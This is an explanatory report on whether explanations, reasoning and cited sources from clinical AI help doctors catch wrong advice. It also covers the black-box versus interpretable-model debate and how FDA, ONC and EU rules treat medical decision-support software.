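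The explanations helped most when the scorers did their own work first and then used the AI to check it. Their typical accuracy in marking individual arousals was about 30% better than with the AI's unexplained marks. Working this way took longer, though, and most of the scorers preferred having help from the start. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. The 30% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers measured accuracy against the same clinical standard they had used to train the network, so a scorer who copied the network would tend to do well.

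### Advice that is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states took part, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

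The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI advice, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. For the next six, they saw predictions from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. For the last patient, the advice came from an imaginary colleague instead of the AI.

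| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Clinicians who followed the biased model erred mostly by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The heat maps recovered just over two points of the lost accuracy, a gain that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant.

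The researchers meant the faults to be obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Sarah Jabbour, the lead researcher, told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. Most of the harm from the biased models remained even when clinicians saw the maps.

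Naiseh and colleagues found something similar in a chemotherapy prescribing study with 41 physicians and pharmacists, one of the two studies with mixed results in Rosenbacke's review. Participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than other kinds of explanation. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

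The evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues describe an experiment that varied whether the advice was correct. In it, clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

### When following more advice helps

If an explanation makes a doctor more likely to follow all advice, right or wrong, its value depends on how often the advice is right when the doctor initially disagrees with it, because a doctor who already agrees has nothing to change.

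In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, a doctor's first opinion differs from the software's advice on every patient, and either the doctor or the software is right each time. Without an explanation, the doctor switches to the software's answer for 40% of the patients, and with one, for 60%. The doctor can't tell good advice from bad, so these rates are the same whether the software is right or wrong.

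| | Software right for 80 of the 100 | Software right for 30 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers without an explanation | 44 | 54 |
| Correct final answers with an explanation | 56 | 46 |

In the first column, the doctor without an explanation accepts 40% of the 80 correct suggestions (32) and rejects 60% of the 20 wrong ones (12), for a total of 44 correct answers. With an explanation, the doctor accepts 48 correct suggestions and rejects 8 wrong ones, for a total of 56. In the second column, the same change in behaviour leads to eight fewer correct answers, because most of the extra advice the doctor follows is wrong.

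In general, if the explanation raises switching by *d* and the software is right in a share *q* of disagreements, the share of correct answers changes by

$$dq - d(1-q) = d(2q-1)$$

This is positive only if *q* is above one half.

A model's overall accuracy can be much higher than *q*, the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Suppose the model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, an emergency doctor for 800 and a specialist for 950, and that the model and the doctor are never both wrong about the same patient. The model and the emergency doctor disagree about 300 patients, and the model is right about 200 of them. The model and the specialist disagree about 150 patients, and the model is right about 50. Suppose an explanation makes both doctors switch to the model's answer in 20 percentage points more of their disagreements, equally often when the model is right and when it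 is wrong. The emergency doctor would then get 20 more answers right and the specialist 10 fewer.

So an explanation that helps a beginner can hurt an expert, even if both react to it in the same way. An explanation helps at any value of *q* if it makes doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, as the heat maps did in Senoner's experiment.

### Language models that give their reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how a language model's written reasons affect doctors' diagnoses. Their 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They worked without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since overtaken:

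- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy over no AI.

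Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right. Their figures on how often radiologists agreed with the model's diagnosis only partly support this. The table shows cases where the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong. For the list of five diagnoses, it counts agreement with the top one.

| Format | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
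|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The reasoning led to far fewer mistakes than the list, but radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often without reasoning as with it. They also followed 94.0% of diagnoses that were right but had faulty reasoning, so they can't have relied on the reasoning very much. Some may have recognised the disease themselves.

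Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning in cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison excludes the cases where the format changed whether the advice was correct, and the reasoning still helped in a regression that adjusted for correctness. It is unclear how much of the 12.2-point gain came from the explanation itself. GPT-4 on its own did better than any of the groups of radiologists.

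Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. Text that identifies the relevant facts, weighs them and reaches a conclusion looks like human thought. A user may then treat the model as able to make judgements and, if it also seems cleverer than the user, defer to it. Lack and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, and in Spitzer's experiment radiologists did not follow wrong diagnoses more often when they saw reasoning than when they saw only a diagnosis. But the radiologists were willing to accept correct diagnoses with faulty reasoning, which fits the concern that people don't read such text critically.

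### Language models that cite sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how cited sources affect the decisions of 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model answers, then shows the passages the model used.

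Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues then looked at decisions where either the physician or CORA had been right at first, but not both.

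| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw at least one supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a passage supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians switched away from a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

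The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused this. The researchers did not choose which answers would have supporting citations, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, although the instructions were to judge the two separately. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

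When CORA gave a supporting citation, doctors were 43 percentage points more likely to adopt right advice and 57 points more likely to abandon right answers for wrong advice. If the citations caused these differences, the earlier arithmetic implies that they would help on balance if CORA was right in more than about 57% of such disagreements. It was right in 171 of 219, or 78%. That share could easily fall below 57% for a less accurate system with equally convincing citations, or for CORA itself if its users were better doctors.

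### Why the results differ

Users' expertise explains some of the variation. Beginners have more to gain, and software is more often right when it disagrees with them. Strong and colleagues suggest that less experienced clinicians may benefit more from AI but also accept its mistakes more readily. They treat this as a hypothesis because the studies define experience in different ways.

The effect also depends on the form of the explanation. Of the 53 studies in the review that looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or made clinicians rely on the AI too much. A heat map, a list of diagnoses and a quoted guideline give a doctor different things to check, so a result for one is weak evidence about another.

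The studies disagree partly because researchers showed clinicians different advice. If all the advice is correct, relying on it more improves clinicians' accuracy, whereas relying more on a deliberately biased model lowers it. Neither kind of experiment shows how often a particular hospital's software is wrong, which the hospital would need to know to judge whether an explanation would help.

Limited time can also change how explanations affect clinicians. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about explanations for cancer prescriptions and found that participants often skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, didn't want to delay the decision, or found them redundant or too complicated. Others read explanations mainly to confirm what they already thought. Strong and colleagues also report cases of over-reliance under time pressure. The physicians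 in Chanda's experiment had to rate every citation before they could continue, which clinicians on a busy ward probably wouldn't do.

Nearly all these experiments used written cases, and the results could be better or worse in real care. A doctor treating a patient can repeat the examination or order another test, which may expose bad advice. But software that is right for weeks may make the doctor less watchful than a volunteer who knows the study is about AI. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong's review focused on putting a system into use, and few of the others followed patients to see whether better decisions led to better outcomes.

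The experiments described here tested explanations added to opaque systems. None gave clinicians a readable model, such as a point score, and compared it with a black box. A readable model could make wrong advice easier to reject, but people can skip a list of points just as they skip a heat map, so whether it helps needs to be tested in separate experiments.

### What helps doctors reject wrong advice

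One approach is to make people think before they accept advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Hatherley and colleagues give the examples of making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before the software shows its advice. Kraft and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users often deferred to mistaken suggestions unless the software prompted them to think this way.

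Recording a judgement first does not fully protect physicians from bad advice. All of Chanda's physicians did so, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. It may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming their own ideas, but did little afterwards. A hospital might therefore have to choose between benefiting more from good advice and guarding better against bad advice.

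Hatherley and colleagues also suggest showing several recommendations instead of one, but the results so far are discouraging. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw five diagnoses followed the top one 80% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think a long list looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) varied how directly software gave advice to 228 American critical care physicians, but did not test explanations. For complex sepsis cases, physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a few treatments to avoid. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each patient.

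Always following the single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those given options to consider, 42.9% for those given treatments to avoid, and 47.1% for those without AI. The single recommendation was significantly better than the list of treatments to avoid, but not significantly better than no AI.

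Physicians often improved on poor recommendations by choosing a similar plan, for example by following the advice on fluids but not on drugs that raise blood pressure. A study that recorded only whether they followed the advice would have missed this. However, physicians with AI chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without it, and the increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good.

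Training clinicians has mixed results. Studies in Strong's review that taught clinicians about a tool, its explanations and its uncertainty reported more appropriate reliance, particularly among beginners. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI. Chanda and colleagues propose that software should warn users when its search found only weak evidence, and show whether a source proves the answer or is merely on the same subject. This seems worth testing, because the physicians in their study kept 23 of 25 correct answers when they could see that the evidence was lacking.

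Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is wrong. The study had 105 physicians, who each treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, without explaining why. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

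The physicians saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the right answer was 50 for both. On average, only about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive went without the drug, too few to show how that group did without it. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that either.

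## Testing or understanding: the ethical argument and the rules

In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians treating imaginary patients never worked out from the results that the AI's labels were meaningless. If doctors can't spot such a fault while treating patients, someone has to find it earlier, either by testing the software or by understanding how it works. Philosophers disagree about whether patients should depend on testing or understanding, and American law uses both.

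### The case for a well-tested black box

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for testing in a 2019 article, *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it helps. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows how, and that the same should apply to software. Other writers have cited penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy as further examples.

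London then argues that a hospital puts patients at risk when it picks a less accurate model or prefers a less accurate human. Without concrete assurance of some benefit to offset that risk, London wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out to answer this passage.

London's charge of prejudice applies only to choosing the simpler model as a matter of policy, without evidence that patients benefit. It would not apply to a hospital that tried both models and chose the readable one because its doctors made better decisions with it.

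How many lives a preference for readable models puts at risk depends on the data. For tables of clinical variables, the fair comparisons in Christodoulou's review found no difference on average between regression and machine learning, so a hospital that insists on a readable model usually loses little performance. In the worked example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, a 0.02 gap in AUC meant that the weaker model failed to flag three more of the 100 who die. London's criticism is strongest for scans, because nobody has a white-box model that works from the raw image.

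A related argument is that we shouldn't demand more of a program than of a colleague, because people are black boxes too. Doctors are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. But a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question ("did you know he's on steroids?") and get an answer that changes the advice. Doctors can't do this with a risk score, though they can with a language model. The comparison also leaves out how doctors come to trust a colleague, largely by seeing how her past judgements turned out. That is a form of testing, so the argument works better as support for London than as a reason to stop worrying about opaque software.

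### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The drugs on London's list have been tested in a way that most prediction models have not. Before a new drug reaches patients today, its maker normally has to show in randomised trials that people who take it do better than people who don't. Developers of a prediction model usually show that it ranked past patients well, which is closer to showing that a drug reaches the right organ than that it helps patients. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, long before anyone ran randomised trials, but it has since been tested in many of them.

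The pneumonia records show why the kind of test matters. A model that learned from them that asthma lowers the risk of death would pass external validation at any hospital that sent its asthmatics to intensive care. A trial in which doctors used the model to decide whom to send home could expose the mistake, because some of the asthmatics sent home would die.

Even a trial might miss the harm to asthmatics, though. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, half of them managed with the model, and a tenth of each half have asthma. If the model's advice doubled deaths among the asthmatics from 5 in 100 to 10 in 100, the trial would record five extra deaths in a group where about 100 people would have died anyway. Looking only at asthmatics wouldn't settle the matter, because even with a harmless model, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more deaths, in either direction, in about one such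 trial in seven. Someone who read the model and noticed the weight on asthma could find the problem without a trial.

Drugs are also more stable than predictive models. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, whereas the newer Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory to catch the same share of cases. Developers also change software, as Epic did when it replaced a regression with a combination of decision trees. A hospital that had tested the first version had learned little about the second.

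Patients and their care also change. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, a model trained on its old records would immediately start making wrong predictions about them, whereas the new policy wouldn't alter what aspirin does in the body.

Still, this argument can be taken too far. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. A drug can be safe for most patients and dangerous for some without anyone noticing for a long time. Lithium is a good example of how to manage a black box. Its effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so doctors check the level in each patient's blood. The equivalent for a prediction model would be to check its calibration on local patients regularly and after each update.

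However much a hospital tests it, a risk score differs from a drug in that a doctor who adds her own knowledge of a patient to the score may count a fact twice if the score already includes it.

### The reply that benefit depends on use

Joshua Hatherley also co-wrote the 2026 defence of explanation tools, but the 2023 paper is more sceptical of them. It says they add a second source of uncertainty, because a doctor has to trust the explanation as well as the model. It also distinguishes an explanation of how software reached an answer from a justification, which is a reason to think the answer is right. A doctor who disagrees with the software needs a justification.

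The main argument, however, is about readable models and accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues point out that accurate output doesn't help a patient until a clinician acts on it. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to draw their attention to suspicious areas and didn't mind if it was often wrong. Clinicians may also ignore a system they can't understand. If enough of them do, developers have a reason to build readable models, even if the clinicians' reluctance is mere prejudice.

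The worked example of the pneumonia patients can test this. At the same number of false alarms, the better model flagged 67 of the 100 patients who die and the weaker one flagged 64. Suppose the better model is the black box. If doctors act on 80% of the readable model's flags, they reach about 51 of the dying patients. They would reach as many with the black box by acting on only 76% of its flags, so its advantage would disappear if they were slightly less willing to follow it. If the black box had flagged 80 of the 100 instead, doctors would have to ignore more than a third of its flags before the readable model did better.

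So when the gap in accuracy is small, the reply to London is good in principle, but doctors may not actually be more reluctant to follow black boxes. The paper relies on studies of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. One of these studies, by Michael Yeomans and colleagues, concerned a program that recommended jokes. The studies find the aversion mostly in people who are experts in the subject, who have seen the program make a mistake, or who think it is opaque.

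The evidence suggests that opacity may harm patients more through too much trust in models than too little. In experiments, hospital clinicians followed a deliberately biased model closely enough to lose 11 points of accuracy, and physicians prescribed a drug according to meaningless labels. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model without seeing its equation. This doesn't refute Hatherley and colleagues, who claim only that how much good an accurate model does depends on how people respond to it. To help, making a model readable would have to reduce trust where it is misplaced. The experiments didn't compare readable models with black boxes, so there is no evidence yet that it would.

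The claim that developers should cater to a prejudice is weaker because it rests on what clinicians say they prefer, but committees, not bedside clinicians, usually choose what a hospital installs.

The two sides disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London doesn't claim that accuracy always wins, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits and may become safe enough to use. They disagree about who has to produce the evidence. London puts the burden on anyone who would choose the less accurate model, while his critics put it on anyone who assumes that the more accurate model will be better for patients. A trial that gave each model to a different group of doctors and then followed their patients would provide the evidence both sides ask for.

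### When American software counts as a medical device

In the United States, medical software can reach doctors by two routes, which correspond roughly to the two sides of this argument. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Clearance, the usual way onto the market, requires the maker to show that a product is as safe and effective as one already on sale, but not that anyone can follow its calculation. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition, so its makers don't need FDA review.

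To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies.
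3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion puts into law the idea that a doctor should be able to check the advice, but it sets a lower standard than interpretability. The FDA recommends that developers describe, in plain language, what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and validated it, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed in studies. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data for the patient. A developer may give "AI/ML techniques" as the general method, keep the software proprietary and leave the weights unpublished.

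A black box could therefore meet the fourth criterion if its developer disclosed enough about it. One of the FDA's examples of software that fails the criterion shows how much disclosure is needed. A hypothetical program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the label states its purpose, intended users and overall performance. It still counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which inputs it uses, whether the training and test patients were separate, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

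The developer could address the last complaint by adding a SHAP chart. But the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion include no check that such a chart accurately reflects the model, so a developer might meet the standard with a misleading explanation.

### Three tools and four criteria

This table is a reading of the guidance for three kinds of tool, not a set of FDA rulings.

| Criterion | CURB65 calculator | Network that reads chest X-rays | Language model that cites guidelines |
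|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets it | Fails | Meets it, unless the doctor uploads a scan or heart trace |
| 2. Medical information only | Meets it | Fails | Meets it if the sources are reliable |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it if it offers options | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis | Meets it more easily with several options than with one answer |
| 4. Basis open to review | Meets it, unless the decision is time-critical | Cannot rescue it from the first criterion | Depends on the sources shown and on what the developer discloses |

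The calculator uses the patient's age, mental state, urea, breathing rate and blood pressure. The FDA treats a single laboratory result or a routine blood pressure reading as medical information. But software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements to detect a patient getting worse is analysing a pattern, so it fails the first criterion. If a hospital calculated a point score every hour from bedside monitor readings, the score might count as a medical device, even though it is a simple sum.

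One of the FDA's examples for the third criterion, a program that lists guideline-based options for diagnosing and treating adults with symptoms of pneumonia, fits CURB65 well. A program that returns a single risk has a less secure regulatory position, because the FDA generally holds that specific diagnostic or treatment outputs fail this criterion. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that predicts future heart disease and stroke from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such scores may therefore avoid regulation because the agency chooses not to enforce the rules, a choice it could reverse by changing the guidance.

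The X-ray network fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, however its makers build or explain it. A program that only measured a nodule's size, using steps any doctor could follow, would also fail, because taking measurements on an image counts as analysing it. But if a radiologist looks at the same scan and types "8 mm nodule, right upper lobe", a program that works from her report can meet the criterion. The FDA applies this distinction to a program that drafts summaries of radiology findings. The program falls outside the agency's focus if it uses the radiologist's findings, but within it if it analyses the image itself.

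Drawing the line at images makes sense because a doctor can check a typed blood pressure against the patient, and a list of guideline criteria against the patient's record, but can't check how a network turned pixels into a diagnosis. Black boxes also have their clearest advantage in accuracy on scans, so the law requires testing where London's argument is strongest. The rule fits simple image software less well, since that software has to go through the same process even though a doctor could understand it.

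The language model is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose it works like CORA, searching guidelines and a textbook before it answers and showing the passages it used. The FDA's second criterion accepts peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and similar independently verified information. A model that answers from whatever it finds on the web would have trouble meeting that standard. A ranked list of possible treatments meets the third criterion, but a single diagnosis would avoid enforcement only if the alternatives were highly improbable.

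Two of the FDA's examples show what the fourth criterion requires. A program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies qualifies because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression treatments is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the matching studies. A language model that linked to complete guidelines and explained how each one applied to the patient would therefore meet some of the requirements. Its developer would also have to describe the data and the validation well enough for a doctor to judge whether the model suits her patients, which is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet.

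Even then, the model may have found its citations only after producing an answer, so they might not be the basis for the recommendation. The CORA experiment is more troubling for the law. Congress treated the chance to review the basis for advice as a safeguard against relying on that advice, but physicians in the experiment usually gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

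The guidance leaves AI largely unaddressed, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, but it doesn't change the criteria, so developers still have to work from the January guidance. The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so a chatbot that gives the same advice directly to patients can't use it.

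### When there is no time to check

Even the most readable model can lose its exemption if it is used for urgent decisions. The FDA considers software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion, which it expects to be worse in urgent situations.

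The FDA does not focus its oversight on the program that predicts heart disease and stroke if it predicts future events in general. If the same program, with the same inputs, predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. The agency likewise does not focus on software that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but it does focus on software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements.

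In these cases, being readable doesn't keep software from counting as a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device takes a radiologist's score for a stroke patient's head scan and applies a scoring algorithm to decide whether to start a particular drug. A doctor could probably do that calculation on paper. The FDA also lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis, which on a plain reading would cover Epic's 2018 regression even if Epic had published every weight.

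This is sensible for a model with dozens of inputs, which no doctor could review while a patient deteriorates. It suits a five-item score less well, because a doctor can check CURB65 in a few seconds. It is also unclear whether deciding to admit someone with pneumonia is time-critical. The patient may need antibiotics within hours, but the choice between a ward and home can often wait for a blood result. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". In January 2026 the agency moved the restriction on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, but Covington thinks its approach remains the same.

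The law therefore relies on understanding when the doctor has time to think and on testing when she doesn't. Some clinicians would probably agree, such as those in the ECG interviews who cared more about accuracy than about how the program worked.

### The label on the health record

Until recently, the federal government also used a third approach, requiring developers to disclose facts about their models without FDA review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the certification criterion that required the disclosures, covers decision support inside the record.

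From 1 January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, gives examples such as who developed the tool and who paid for it, its intended and out-of-scope uses, a description of the training and test data, and whether it used demographic details or social circumstances as inputs. The descriptions had to be in plain language and no more than one link away.

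The published examples of these attributes cover how developers built and tested a tool but not its equation, so Epic could have supplied them for a secret regression without making it any more readable. A hospital would have learned which patients the model was trained on and how well it performed, which is most of what London would want to know. But it would not have seen the model's weights, so it could not have found a problem such as a negative weight on asthma.

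ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from December 2024, urged clinicians to tell their leaders and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" On 29 December 2025, the health department proposed a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 (volume 91, page 67916). When it takes effect on 28 December 2026, it removes the requirement to provide the 31 attributes and the requirement that developers apply risk management to their predictive tools.

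Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about AI in healthcare, summarises the reasons the office gave: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in care. The department expects savings of 1.55 billion dollars from the whole of HTI-5, which drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so the figure doesn't show what the labels themselves cost.

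Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the labels were always mainly for the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, rather than for clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong objection because, if they are right, the low number of clinicians opening the labels doesn't show whether the intended readers used them. The objection would be stronger with figures on how many hospital committees used the labels, but neither the office's summary of reasons nor the essay gives any.

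The essay warns that many tools inside the health record also fall outside FDA review, which would leave only the rule against discrimination. That slightly overstates the gap, because a developer who wants to stay outside FDA review must still let clinicians review the basis for the advice. The FDA's recommendations for doing so cover much of what was on the old label, including intended use, inputs, training data and validation results. But developers judge for themselves whether they meet that test, and no one has to check their judgment before the software goes on sale. A hospital that wants the full list from 2027 on can ask for it in the purchase contract.

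Nonalgorithmic also describes a case in which records of a system's decisions revealed more than a label could have. WISeR is a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and overturned the AI's result for 58% of them, which raised total approvals to 84%. This was an insurance decision, not a diagnosis, and the system may have been built to pass doubtful requests to a person. Even so, it was possible to find out how often people disagreed with the AI without understanding the model, although someone had to keep the records and a campaign group had to sue to see them.

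### What European law requires

The European Union asks for both testing and a degree of understanding for the same product. Its medical device law usually requires an independent body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds duties.

Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias and decide to disregard the output. Neither article requires a white-box model, so a deep network with good instructions and a well-tested display could comply. A plain CURB65 calculator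 probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

These duties don't yet bind the makers of medical devices. Under the Act as passed, they would apply to AI in such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest, and the following month it proposed that most of the duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. Developers planning around either date should first check which version is in force.

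The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. That right covers a separate list of uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but leaves out most medical devices. A patient whom a hospital sent home on the advice of triage software might be able to get an explanation, but a patient whose scan a network misread probably could not.

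The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision that a computer makes alone and that significantly affects them. A doctor who weighs a risk score with other evidence is making the decision herself, so the right normally wouldn't apply. But in a 2023 case about credit, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person using it relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose staff nearly always followed a score might owe its patients an explanation.

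In 2025 the court ruled in another credit case on what such an explanation must contain. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and a complex mathematical formula is not enough. A hospital could not answer a patient's request just by printing the weights of a logistic regression. It would have to explain, for instance, that the patient's age and urea raised the estimated risk, and by roughly how much. This is easy to do truthfully with a point score but much harder with a network whose explanation tools disagree.

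## Which models have entered care

In surveys, most clinicians say they want to understand the AI systems they work with, but that preference has not determined which models hospitals use. Clinical guidelines are still full of point scores and regressions, and most American hospitals now also use software that nobody can read.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA's public list of AI-based devices allowed onto the American market had 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them (76%) and cardiology, the second-largest field, for 154 (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*).

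Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that radiology's share of authorised AI-enabled devices peaked at 85.5% from 2020 to 2022 and fell to 77.5% over the next three years. They attribute radiology's lead to the early digitisation of scans, large labelled collections of images, and scanner makers that could add AI to machines they were already selling. They counted authorisations, not products, so an updated version of a device can appear as a second entry.

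The list gives each device's maker, specialty and date but not how its model works, so nobody can count the white-box models on it. Most of the devices work with images, though, and no white-box model works from a raw image, so most are probably black boxes.

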